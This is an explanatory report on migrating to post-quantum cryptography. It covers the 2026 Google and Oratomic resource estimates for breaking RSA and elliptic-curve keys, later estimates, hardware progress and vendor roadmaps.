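# Post-quantum cryptography migration after the 2026 Google and Oratomic papers

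## What a quantum computer would break and what replaces it

Public-key cryptography lets two computers with no earlier contact agree on a secret over an open network and prove their identities to each other. Web browsing, banking, messaging and software updates all depend on it. For decades the two main kinds have been RSA (named after its inventors, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) and elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC). A large enough quantum computer would break both, but nobody has built one that large. Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) replaces them with public-key algorithms that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum ones. Moving the world's systems to the new algorithms is slow, and the deadline depends on when a large enough quantum computer arrives.

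In late March 2026 Google's quantum-computing laboratory and Oratomic, a Californian start-up, published separate papers that sharply lowered the estimated resources needed to break these systems. Oratomic's smallest design has about 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Several years ago experts put the number needed in the tens of millions, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. In April Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many of the world's websites, changed its target for full migration to 2029. *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, by Cloudflare's Goldberg and Voci, attributes the change to the two papers. In June an executive order set US federal agencies deadlines of the end of 2030 and the end of 2031 for converting their most sensitive systems.

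### One visit to a secure website

When a customer opens an online shop, a symmetric cipher, usually AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), encrypts nearly everything that passes between browser and server, including the pages, the card number and the order. A symmetric cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. AES is fast and strong, but both ends need a shared key before they can use it, and they start without one. The server can't simply send a key, because anyone along the route could copy it.

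Public-key cryptography gets around this by using linked pairs of keys, a public key that the owner shares and a private key that the owner keeps secret. An ordinary computer can quickly compute the public key from the private one, but it can't feasibly do the reverse. RSA relies on the fact that two huge prime numbers are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that recovering them would take billions of years for large enough numbers. ECC relies on the difficulty of finding a secret number that connects two points on a curve. This is harder for ordinary computers than factoring numbers of the same size, so elliptic-curve keys can be shorter, usually 256 bits compared with 2,048 for a typical RSA key.

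The visit opens with key agreement. The browser and the server each make a fresh key pair for this visit and send each other the public key. Each side then combines its own private key with the other's public key, which gives both the same secret. An eavesdropper who sees the two public keys can't work out the secret from them. Both sides then throw the private keys away, so a thief who later steals the server's long-term key still can't open old sessions. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy, and *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a normal property of modern protocols.

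The browser now shares a secret with another party, but that party could be an impostor sitting between the customer and the shop. So the server also sends a certificate, a short file that ties the shop's domain name to a public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks such claims, signs the certificate digitally. Signing is the other use of a key pair. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The browser checks the chain of signatures from the shop's certificate, usually through an intermediate certificate, to a root certificate that came with the browser or operating system. It also checks a signature that the server has just made over the opening messages of this visit. An impostor can copy the shop's certificate but can't produce the server's signature without the shop's private key.

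AES then encrypts the data, using keys that both sides derive from the agreed secret. That derivation uses a hash function, which reduces a message of any length to a short fingerprint. Signatures also rely on hash functions, because a signature normally covers a fingerprint of the message instead of the message itself.

### What Shor's algorithm reaches

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor devised an algorithm for quantum computers that solves both of the hard problems above. It computes the private key from an RSA or elliptic-curve public key. Longer keys of the same kind are a poor defence because the work needed to break a key grows only as a modest power of its length.

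In the shop visit, this would break both the secrecy of the conversation and the proof of the shop's identity. An attacker who recorded the opening messages has the public keys from the key agreement and could use them to compute the shared secret, derive the AES keys, and decrypt the whole conversation. Forward secrecy would not help, because the attacker does not need to steal anything from the server. An attacker with a certificate authority's private key could also sign a certificate for any domain, and browsers would accept it.

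A quantum computer would not break AES or the hash functions. Moody and colleagues at NIST judge the agency's symmetric and hash standards significantly less vulnerable to known quantum attacks than its public-key standards. They do not expect the migration to replace the symmetric and hash standards, except for a few older ones with a security strength of 112 bits. (A strength of *s* bits means that the best attack takes about 2<sup>*s*</sup> operations.) Any symmetric algorithm with at least 128 bits of strength against ordinary computers also meets the lowest of NIST's five categories of post-quantum security. A quantum computer does speed up the search for a symmetric key, but by far less than it speeds up attacks on public-key cryptography, and AES with a 256-bit key leaves a wide margin.

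### Qubits, error correction and Q-Day

Shor's algorithm has existed for three decades, but the hardware is so hard to build that the algorithm has not been a practical threat to encryption. A physical qubit is a single hardware unit, such as a superconducting circuit or a trapped atom, and slight disturbances corrupt it long before a computation of this length could finish. Error correction spreads the information of one qubit redundantly over many, so that the machine can find and repair a fault in any one of them. The resulting reliable unit is called a logical qubit. In the surface code, the best-known scheme, the physical qubits sit in a rectangular grid and interact only with their neighbours. According to Physics World, this scheme usually needs a few hundred to a few thousand physical qubits for each logical one. Newer codes, which need connections over longer distances, can reduce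 that to about ten or fewer.

Estimates of the machine's size can fall sharply without any change in hardware, because a better error-correcting code, or a version of the algorithm that needs fewer logical qubits, reduces the number of physical qubits required. A qubit count alone is also a poor measure of the threat to encryption. Google's best processor, Willow, has 105 physical qubits. The largest array of neutral atoms, from the laboratory of an Oratomic co-founder, has 6,100, but nobody has yet computed with it.

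A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) is one that can break RSA or elliptic-curve keys of the sizes in use, whether it takes minutes or months per key. Q-Day is the day a CRQC first works, even if the public doesn't learn of it. A government that built the first CRQC would have good reason to keep it secret, so defenders can't count on a public warning.

### The replacements

NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 by inviting cryptographers worldwide to submit candidates. Specialists spent several years trying to break the 69 submissions that met its entry requirements. This process produced three standards, which took effect on 14 August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). All three run as software on ordinary computers, unlike quantum cryptography, which needs special physical equipment.

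ML-KEM takes over key agreement. Both sides end up with the same secret, as in the shop visit, but the exchange works a little differently. One side sends a public key, and the other uses it to produce a secret and a sealed copy of that secret, which only the holder of the private key can open. Two other algorithms, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, produce signatures. NIST intends ML-DSA as the main one and SLH-DSA as a backup, according to its release at the time in Design & Reuse's *NIST Releases First 3 Finalized Post-Quantum Encryption Standards*.

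| Algorithm | Standard | Replaces | Mathematical basis | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | FIPS 203 | RSA and elliptic-curve key agreement | Structured lattices | In force since August 2024 |
| ML-DSA | FIPS 204 | RSA and elliptic-curve signatures | Structured lattices | In force since August 2024 |
| SLH-DSA | FIPS 205 | The same signatures, as a backup | Hash functions | In force since August 2024 |
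| FN-DSA | FIPS 206 | The same signatures, as a further option | Structured lattices | In development |
| HQC | None yet | The same key agreement, as a backup to ML-KEM | Error-correcting codes | NIST's choice since March 2025 |

NIST has not finished another standard since. The 4 December 2026 version of its *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* still lists three. In August the software firm wolfSSL was still waiting for a first public draft of FN-DSA, according to its *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization*.

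ML-KEM, used for key agreement, and ML-DSA, used for signatures, both rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which here are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. If somebody found a good way to solve those problems, signatures could fall back on SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions, but key agreement would have no finished standard to fall back on until HQC is ready. Recent findings by the AI company Anthropic give some basis for this concern, though *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) describes them as theoretical and no threat to current systems.

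For now, the hedge is a hybrid, which combines a classical and a post-quantum algorithm and stays secure as long as either one remains unbroken. Web browsers and servers have converged on a hybrid that pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. If ML-KEM turned out to be flawed, the traffic would still be about as safe from ordinary computers as it was before, but it would not be safe from a CRQC. Moody and colleagues also note that a hybrid adds complexity and usually means a second migration later, to post-quantum algorithms alone.

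### Encryption and authentication

Since the shop visit uses public-key cryptography for two separate purposes, the migration is two jobs, and they run to different clocks.

Post-quantum encryption, meaning post-quantum key agreement, has to be in place well before Q-Day because an adversary can record traffic now and decrypt it once a CRQC exists. This is called harvest now, decrypt later (HNDL). Upgrading the server afterwards doesn't protect traffic that has already been recorded. Any message that must stay secret past Q-Day is therefore already at risk if only RSA or ECC protects it.

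Post-quantum authentication covers signatures and certificates. Attackers gain nothing useful by harvesting this data now, because the browser checks the shop's identity during the visit, and a forgery that becomes possible in 2035 can't affect a visit in 2026. Moody and colleagues therefore say that login and identity systems may keep the old algorithms until a CRQC is available, when their operators will have to switch those algorithms off. Switching them off matters because a server with a post-quantum certificate gains little if browsers still accept a forged classical certificate in its name.

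Migrating authentication takes more coordination than migrating key agreement, even though its deadline is later. Key agreement involves only the two ends of a connection, so updating the browser and server is enough. Goldberg and Voci point out that certificates need coordinated changes to certificate authorities, browsers, servers, the public logs that record certificates and the lists of trusted roots. ML-DSA signatures are also larger than the ones they replace. Some devices must also switch before Q-Day. A car or an industrial controller may check the signature on each software update with code that nobody can change after manufacture. If it will still be running when a CRQC exists, it has to be built to require post-quantum signatures.

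### The plan before March 2026

Until the two papers appeared, the usual planning assumption was that Q-Day would come in 2035 or later. That date was based more on policy than on physics. A White House memorandum of May 2022 set 2035 as the target for migrating and reducing the quantum risk to the United States as far as possible, and Moody and colleagues built NIST's draft transition plan of November 2024 around it. NIST's explainer reported expert estimates that the machine itself would arrive in anywhere from a few years to a few decades. Still, a timetable that allows RSA until 2035 makes sense only if its users don't expect a CRQC much sooner.

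Under the draft, NIST would deprecate the weaker of the old keys after 2030, which means that an organisation may go on using them but accepts the risk. After 2035 it would disallow RSA and ECC altogether. Older NIST guidelines had foreseen a ban on public-key algorithms of 112-bit strength from the start of 2031. The draft reduced this to deprecation because organisations would be moving to post-quantum algorithms in those years anyway.

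RSA-2048 belongs to that 112-bit group. The elliptic curves in common use are stronger against ordinary computers and would have stayed allowed until 2035, according to Entrust's *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). But Oratomic estimates that a quantum computer could break a 256-bit curve faster than RSA-2048, and that a smaller machine would be enough. The draft would thus have restricted RSA-2048 first, even though it is harder for a CRQC to break. NIST's final version of October 2026 deprecates both RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026).

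The schedule was tight even if a CRQC would not exist until 2035. Moody and colleagues use Mosca's theorem, under which an organisation has to start migrating before *X* + *Y* exceeds *Z*, where *X* is the number of years data must stay secret, *Y* the years migration takes, and *Z* the years until a CRQC exists. They estimate that a new standard usually takes 10 to 20 years to be fully integrated. Counting from August 2024, a CRQC in 2035 makes *Z* about 11. After a ten-year migration, the last data sent under the old algorithms would stay secret for about one year. A twenty-year migration would end about nine years after Q-Day.

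## What the Google and Oratomic papers estimated

The two papers appeared on 30 and 31 March 2026 and address different parts of the problem, though people often speak of them as a single result. Google's paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), reduced the amount of computation needed to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. Oratomic took the size of the computation from Google's paper and reduced the number of physical qubits needed to run one that large. Google revised its paper in April to fix a software bug, but the estimates did not change.

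### How a resource estimate works

Both papers give resource estimates, and neither company broke a key or built a machine that could. A resource estimate is a calculation of how many physical qubits a machine would need for a computation and how long it would run. It is based on the number of logical qubits and steps the computation needs and on an assumed quality of hardware.

The steps that matter most are Toffoli gates, elementary operations on three qubits. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that these gates are so resource-intensive on an error-corrected machine that their number largely sets the running time. To compare estimates, it is enough to treat a Toffoli gate as a unit of work. The size of the machine depends on the number of logical qubits, but also on the running time, because a longer computation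 gives errors more chances to occur, and each logical qubit then needs more physical qubits to protect it.

Before March, the best designs for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography kept either the number of logical qubits or the number of Toffoli gates low, but not both. *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, 2026), a EUROCRYPT paper, described a design that needed only about 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. A 2023 design by Litinski needed about 200 million Toffoli gates but more than twice as many logical qubits, or about 9 million physical qubits on a photonic machine.

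Estimates for breaking RSA go back further. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that breaking a 2,048-bit key was estimated to take a billion physical qubits in 2012 and 20 million in 2019. In 2025 Google's Craig Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million. Part of that last reduction came from allowing a longer run, up to a week instead of eight hours.

### Google's half a million qubits

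Babbush and colleagues offer two designs for breaking a 256-bit key. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Both need about as many qubits as the lowest earlier estimate, and less than half as many gates as Litinski's.

They estimate that either design would run on fewer than 500,000 physical superconducting qubits, assuming that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong and that each qubit connects only to its four nearest neighbours on a flat chip. Google's existing processors work roughly this way, so the machine would be a much larger version of a known kind.

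The control electronics need about 10 microseconds to read a measurement and respond to it, and Babbush and colleagues add 50% for other delays. At the resulting 15 microseconds per gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million take about 23. The 100 billion gates of the EUROCRYPT design would take more than 17 days, and the machine would have to be larger to keep errors down for that long.

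Many reports quote nine minutes instead of 18. Half of the computation is the same for every key on a given curve, so a machine could finish that half before it has a target. The shorter figure matters when an attacker has only a brief window, as with a Bitcoin payment that the network has not yet recorded. The difference is negligible for a key that stays in use for months.

Google describes the result as a nearly 20-fold reduction in physical qubits. The comparison is loose because Litinski's estimate of 9 million was for a photonic machine. Some of the reduction comes from the smaller computation, and some from storing idle logical qubits more densely.

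Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney's million-qubit estimate for RSA assumes a chip with no defective qubits. The new half-million-qubit estimate uses a similar layout, so a real machine would probably need additional qubits as spares.

Babbush and colleagues also discuss denser error correction, which could bring a superconducting machine down to about 100,000 qubits. Each qubit would need seven connections, some of them to distant parts of the chip, and nobody has demonstrated that in a superconducting device. A group in Sydney had already proposed a design called Pinnacle, which would break RSA-2048 in about a month with fewer than 100,000 qubits, but with ten connections per qubit. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, called it serious work and found the claim plausible, though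 he had not checked the details. Google's researchers think half a million simple qubits would probably be easier to build than a smaller number of highly connected ones.

### The withheld circuits and the proof

Google's team published its earlier methods for attacking RSA in full. This time it withheld the circuits (the exact sequences of operations) and published only their size. Babbush and colleagues argue that the circuits could help an attacker, but that without the size, defenders would think they had more time than they do. Security researchers often withhold the details of software flaws in a similar way until a fix is available, usually for a few months. Replacing elliptic-curve cryptography takes years, so Google set no date for releasing the circuits. The company consulted the US government before publishing, and Babbush and Neven urge other research teams to follow the same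 practice.

Google published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify a statement without learning the secret behind it. It did so because an estimate that nobody can check is hard to trust, and a false alarm can itself damage cryptocurrency markets. The proof covers only the claim that Google has a circuit of a given size for one component of the computation, and that this circuit gives the right answer on most inputs. A program tested the secret circuit on about 9,000 random inputs, and the proof certifies that the program ran and that the circuit passed.

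This component accounts for most of the resources required, so the totals for logical qubits and Toffoli gates follow from it fairly directly. The figure of half a million physical qubits also depends on assumptions about the error rate, the layout of the chip and the speed of the electronics, which readers have to judge as they would in any other paper.

The first version of the proof had a serious weakness. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm used bugs in Google's testing program to forge a proof that beat Google's on every measure. The forged proof certified a circuit with no Toffoli gates, which is impossible for this task, and Google's software accepted it. Babbush and colleagues revised their paper on 15 April, and its version history notes that the revision patches the bug. Trail of Bits accepts that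 Google's scientific claims stand, but for about two weeks the proof guaranteed much less than it seemed to. The firm also declined to say whether Google was right to keep the circuits secret, since outsiders can't judge that without seeing them.

Open research now supports the numbers better than the proof does. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, September 2026) started from a design that Schrottenloher, one of the EUROCRYPT authors, had published in full. That design needs about 1.5% more logical qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Readers therefore no longer have to trust Google to accept its estimate of the computation's size. The secrecy also gained little time, since an equivalent design was public within months.

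### Fast-clock and slow-clock machines

Babbush and colleagues divide quantum computers by speed. Fast-clock machines use superconducting circuits, photons or electron spins in silicon. Slow-clock machines use neutral atoms or trapped ions, and their basic operations take roughly a hundred to a thousand times as long. One round of error correction takes about a microsecond on a fast-clock machine and at least 100 microseconds on a slow-clock one.

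Both kinds of machine can run Shor's algorithm, but they would threaten different keys at first. At 18 to 23 minutes per key, Google's machine could break 60 to 80 keys a day, including keys that are useful to an attacker for less than an hour. A machine that takes ten days per key could break about 36 a year, so its owner would have to choose targets carefully and would prefer keys that stay valuable for a long time.

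Speeding up a slow-clock machine takes many extra qubits. Google's design sets aside about 25,000 of its half million physical qubits to supply Toffoli gates fast enough to finish in nine minutes. A slow-clock machine would need about 2.5 million qubits to supply them at the same rate, far more than it would need to run the computation slowly. Babbush and colleagues therefore expect the first slow-clock machines to be limited to long-lived keys, though they say a better way of supplying the gates could change this.

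### Oratomic's 10,000 atoms

Oratomic's slow-clock machine uses single atoms as its qubits. Laser beams hold the atoms in place and can also move them. Quanta Magazine (2026) contrasts these qubits with superconducting ones, which run much faster but can't move.

Moving the atoms allows denser error correction than the surface code, in which each physical qubit helps protect only one logical qubit. Because atoms can be brought together and then moved apart, a single atom can help protect many logical qubits. Caltech, where several of the researchers worked, says this takes about five physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with about 1,000 for other techniques. The encoding rate, which is the number of logical qubits divided by the number of physical ones, reaches 20 to 30% in the densest schemes in Oratomic's paper.

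A complete machine needs qubits for computing as well as for storage. Oratomic's smallest design has about eight physical qubits for each logical qubit in the computation, and Google's has about 400. This ratio accounts for most of the difference between their totals of 10,000 and 500,000 physical qubits.

Oratomic describes several versions of the machine, and the versions with more qubits run faster. The smallest has 9,739 qubits and would take just under three years to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. A version with 11,961 qubits would take about 264 days, one with about 19,000 would take about 52 days, and one with about 26,000 would take about 10 days. The abstract says the 26,000-qubit version would take "just a few days", which is shorter than the 10-day estimate in the body of the paper.

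RSA-2048 is much harder than elliptic curves for this kind of machine to break, so Oratomic's paper matters in practice mainly for elliptic curves. A compact version with 11,033 qubits would take 117 years to break RSA-2048, and one with 13,255 qubits would still take decades. Reducing the time to 97 days would require about 102,000 qubits.

All these times assume that one cycle of error correction takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than on Google's machine. That is not an aggressive assumption for neutral atoms, and a shorter cycle would reduce every running time in proportion. The assumed error rates are more demanding. The 9,739-qubit version requires an error rate of at most about 0.07% per operation. A somewhat larger memory raises that limit to about 0.09%, and breaking RSA requires a slightly lower error rate than that.

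The faster versions assume that the machine can carry out 130 Toffoli gates at the same time for an elliptic-curve key and 1,160 for RSA-2048. Researchers had previously designed ways to run hundreds of operations in parallel, but had simulated the errors for only about ten. The faster versions also use error-correcting codes from research that Oratomic had not yet published. Oratomic calls its estimates for these versions preliminary. It thinks further advances could make the machine at least another ten times faster, but expects the number of qubits to fall by no more than about half without better hardware or a smaller computation.

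Outside experts were cautious about whether anyone could build such machines. Maria Violaris of Oxford Quantum Circuits told Physics World that feasibility was hard to judge because it depends on how difficult it is to scale up existing hardware or engineer new kinds.

### How much Oratomic depends on Google

The two papers are only partly independent evidence, because Oratomic's elliptic-curve estimates use Google's two designs directly. Oratomic's compact machines have two memory sizes, which hold up to 1,224 and 1,480 logical qubits, just enough for the 1,200 and 1,450 that Google's designs need.

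Older designs would have given higher estimates. The EUROCRYPT design has more than a thousand times as many Toffoli gates as Google's smaller one. If running time grows in proportion, Oratomic's smallest machine would take around three thousand years per key instead of three. Litinski's design would take more than twice as long as Google's and need about twice the memory. The RSA estimates also rely on Google's work, specifically the methods that Gidney and a colleague published in 2019 and Gidney improved in 2025.

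The two papers therefore provide one new estimate of the computation needed to break an elliptic-curve key and two estimates of the machine that would carry it out. Both papers rely on Google's count, so an error in it would have undermined both, but Schrottenloher's open design makes such an error unlikely. That design does not support Oratomic's error correction, which is Oratomic's own contribution and has to be assessed separately.

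Google's counts are for secp256k1, which Bitcoin uses, while Oratomic's abstract gives its running time for P-256, which is common on the web. The two keys have the same length, but secp256k1 has a special form that simplifies the arithmetic. In Schrottenloher's work, a version that handles any curve of this size needs about 50% more Toffoli gates and hardly any more qubits. The ten-day estimate might therefore be closer to 15 days for P-256, unless someone tailors a design to that curve too. The difference would matter little for planning a migration.

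### The dispute on SciRate

Within a day of publication, a commenter on SciRate, a site where physicists discuss new papers, accused Oratomic of hype. The commenter said the paper "lacks a self-consistent and transparent accounting of resources" and pointed to the 117 years that the smallest machine would need to break RSA-2048. A forum thread, ipnon (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10k reconfigurable atomic qubits*, preserves part of the criticism and the authors' reply.

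Four of Oratomic's authors replied that they mainly studied elliptic curves, and that the commenter had picked the slowest case from a range the paper openly reports. They listed each version's qubit count and running time together and denied combining the size of one with the speed of another. They also noted that, according to the paper, breaking RSA takes ten to a hundred times longer.

The case for the Oratomic paper's accounting is stronger than the case against it, because the results give a running time for each machine and readers who get that far can see the trade-off. The presentation is easier to criticise. The title and abstract lead with 10,000 qubits, but the only running time in the abstract is for a machine more than twice that size. A reader could easily conclude that 10,000 atoms would break a key in a few days, when the paper's own figure is nearly three years. The reply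 also doesn't remove the doubts about the ten-day version, which depends on parallel operations that nobody has simulated at the necessary scale.

### Estimates since March

Estimates have continued to fall. In July, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached 835 logical qubits for a 256-bit curve in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition*. The same group had needed 1,333 in April, according to *ECC Attack Circuit Drops to 835 Logical Qubits* (2026). The new figure is well below Google's 1,200, but *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* notes that the circuit uses substantially more Toffoli gates. On a slow-clock machine in particular, the added runtime could outweigh the reduction in qubits.

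*Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026), from October, avoids that trade. It reports an 893-qubit version of the component that Google's proof covers, with no more Toffoli gates than Google's limit. That is about a quarter fewer qubits than the 1,175 in Google's smaller version. The number of physical qubits would not necessarily fall by the same proportion, because a machine also needs them for jobs other than holding the logical qubits.

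Two further papers estimate the resources a complete machine would need. In one, Häner and colleagues at IonQ, which builds trapped-ion computers, cut the computation to about 40 million Toffoli gates and estimate that 19,397 physical qubits could break a secp256k1 key in 25.7 days. Each attempt would have a 63% chance of success, so breaking a key would take about 41 days on average. The machine size and running time are close to Oratomic's range, though trapped ions are a different kind of slow-clock hardware.

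The estimate that differs most from those in the March papers is for a fast-clock machine. In late October, Londe and colleagues, mostly from the company Alice & Bob, estimated in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) that about 23,000 qubits could break RSA-2048 in 3.14 days. A secp256k1 key would need at most 30,000 qubits and one hour. This machine would be both small and fast, whereas Google's distinction had suggested a choice between a large, fast machine and a small, slow one.

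Its headline figures are for a machine built from cat qubits. Ordinary qubits suffer from two types of error, bit-flips and phase-flips, and a machine has to correct both. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that strongly suppress bit-flips, so the machine mainly has to correct phase-flips. The headline figures assume no bit-flips, which in practice means that a qubit goes about 100 years without one. If a bit-flip occurred about once an hour instead, the RSA machine would need about 45,000 qubits, still less than a twentieth of Gidney's million. This advantage depends on phase-flip errors staying at about one in 2,000.

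| Estimate | Key | Machine | Physical qubits | Time per key | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% error rate |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | Under 1 million | Under a week | 0.1% error rate, no defective qubits |
| Pinnacle, early 2026 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | Under 100,000 | About a month | Ten connections per qubit |
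| Chevignard and colleagues, early 2026 | 256-bit curve | None specified | About 1,100 logical qubits | Over 100 billion Toffoli gates | Counts the computation only |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | secp256k1 | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18 or 23 minutes | 0.1% error rate, four neighbours per qubit |
| Oratomic, March 2026, smallest | 256-bit curve | Neutral atoms | 9,739 | Just under 3 years | 1 ms cycle, 0.07% error rate |
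| Oratomic, March 2026, fastest | 256-bit curve | Neutral atoms | About 26,000 | About 10 days | 1 ms cycle, 130 gates in parallel |
| Oratomic, March 2026, smallest | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | 11,033 | 117 years | 1 ms cycle, error rate below 0.09% |
| Oratomic, March 2026, fastest | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days | 1 ms cycle, 1,160 gates in parallel |
| Häner and colleagues, September 2026 | secp256k1 | Trapped ions | 19,397 | 25.7 days | 63% chance of success per attempt |
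| Londe, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | 1 µs cycle, no bit-flips |
| Londe, October 2026 | secp256k1 | Cat qubits | At most 30,000 | 1 hour | 1 µs cycle, no bit-flips |

The companies that proposed machines for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography in 2026 all have a commercial interest in the hardware they describe. Google works on superconducting qubits, Oratomic on neutral atoms, IonQ on trapped ions and Alice & Bob on cat qubits, and each has reason to choose assumptions that make its own approach look practical. This is less of a concern for the counts of logical qubits and Toffoli gates, because academic groups with no machine to sell have published similar figures. The physical qubit totals warrant more caution. Three companies estimated between 10,000 and 30,000 qubits, but they made different hardware assumptions, and nobody has yet met any of those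 assumptions in a machine of that size.

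## How far the papers move the expected date

The resource estimates in the March papers give a machine's size and running time, but not when anyone will build it. A hardware roadmap gives the year by which a company hopes to build a machine of a given size. A forecast gives the probability that a CRQC will exist by a certain date. People often confuse these and treat an estimate of 10,000 qubits as if it predicted a date.

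If the largest machines doubled in size every year, and size were the only obstacle, Google's nearly 20-fold reduction in the physical qubits needed would bring Q-Day forward by roughly log<sub>2</sub> 20, or 4.3 years. If they doubled every two years, the shift would be roughly 8.6 years. The true shift is probably smaller, because a machine also has to reach the required error rate and speed, and a forecaster who already expected better algorithms would have counted part of the gain in advance.

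### What machines had done by December 2026

Oratomic's paper, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), lists what neutral-atom experiments had achieved by March. The array of 6,100 atoms did no computing. A separate machine performed error-corrected operations on up to about 500 atoms, roughly a twentieth of the number in Oratomic's smallest design. Its error rate was about half the threshold below which adding physical qubits makes a logical qubit more reliable. Cain and colleagues see a path to a tenth of that threshold.

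Other experiments replaced lost atoms while the machine ran, or produced 360,000 laser traps but put no atoms in them. Accurate operations between pairs of atoms need intense laser light, and so far they have worked only across regions of a few hundred atoms.

The 500-atom machine was also slower than Oratomic's estimates assume. It took several milliseconds per cycle of error correction, rather than one, though its builders had not tried to make it fast. At three milliseconds per cycle, the machine estimated to take ten days per key would take a month, and the smallest machine would take almost nine years.

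Neutral-atom groups made progress later in the year. In June, Atom Computing ran repeated rounds of error correction, and its logical error rate fell as it added physical qubits, according to Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026). In September, Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but Ivezic notes in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (2026) that the code could detect errors but not correct them. Operators can discard any short run in which an error appears, but this doesn't work for a computation lasting days, because almost every attempt would contain an error.

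Trapped-ion machines have fewer qubits but very low error rates. Hughes (2026) reports in *'A new record in quantum error correction'* that Quantinuum's Helios processor reached a record-low failure rate of 0.0005%. Naru News' *What is a logical qubit* explains that this is the chance of one logical qubit, made of 73 physical ones, failing in one round of checks, and that the experiment only stored information. A ten-day run with one-millisecond cycles has about 860 million cycles, so at Quantinuum's rate a single logical qubit would fail more than 4,000 times, and the computation needs over a thousand logical qubits. Cain and colleagues calculate that their larger memory would fail about once in 100 billion cycles, but they extrapolated that figure from simulations. Larger codes suppress errors steeply, so the gap is easier to close than its size suggests.

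Computing with logical qubits is harder than storing them. In November, Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase reported a computation that used 12 logical qubits, built from 97 physical ones, and 2,132 two-qubit operations. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), the researchers did not show that the whole computation was fault-tolerant, meaning that no single fault could ruin it. Google's design for breaking an elliptic-curve key needs at least 70 million Toffoli gates, each of which takes many physical operations.

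On 2 December Quantinuum reported a fault-tolerant computation with a universal set of operations, enough in principle to run any quantum algorithm. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Rehman, 2026) describes how graphics processors identified which errors had occurred while the computation was running. A code-breaking machine would have to do this throughout its run.

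In November, Google researchers reported a task run on up to 105 superconducting qubits. Google's design calls for half a million, nearly 5,000 times as many. In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a computation on logical circuits that leading classical simulation methods could not reproduce, and gave evidence that the answer was right. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports a calculation with 70 logical qubits this autumn.

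Logical qubit counts like 12, 30 and 70 are hard to compare because the codes behind them offer such different levels of protection. Microsoft and Qolab have proposed four conditions that a logical qubit should meet to be called scalable, and Ivezic (2026) tests ten studies against them in *Scalable Logical Qubits*.

None of these results combines all the capabilities a CRQC needs. The array with thousands of atoms did not compute, the most reliable logical qubit only stored information, and the runs that did compute were short. Oratomic's machine would have to combine thousands of atoms, dense codes, fast cycles, a steady supply of fresh atoms and real-time decoding, and run for at least days. Cain and colleagues say these capabilities "appear to be mutually compatible" but expect that integrating them will take substantial work.

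### What the roadmaps promise

IBM aims for 200 logical qubits by 2029 and about 2,000 by 2033, according to GovInsider's *The road to quantum safety runs through the IT department*. Google's two designs need 1,200 and 1,450 logical qubits, so IBM's machines would become large enough for both between those dates. If the number of qubits grew by a constant percentage each year, it would reach 1,200 around 2032. The 893-qubit circuit published in October would bring that date forward by about six months.

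The same roadmap gives another estimate of how far Google's paper moves the date. Litinski's 2023 design, the best earlier one with a practical number of gates, needed more than twice as many logical qubits. At IBM's planned rate of growth, the number of logical qubits doubles in about 1.2 years. On this roadmap, Google's paper therefore brings the date forward by a year or somewhat more, compared with four to nine years in the calculation above. This comparison doesn't capture Oratomic's contribution, because that reduces the number of physical qubits per logical qubit on a different kind of hardware.

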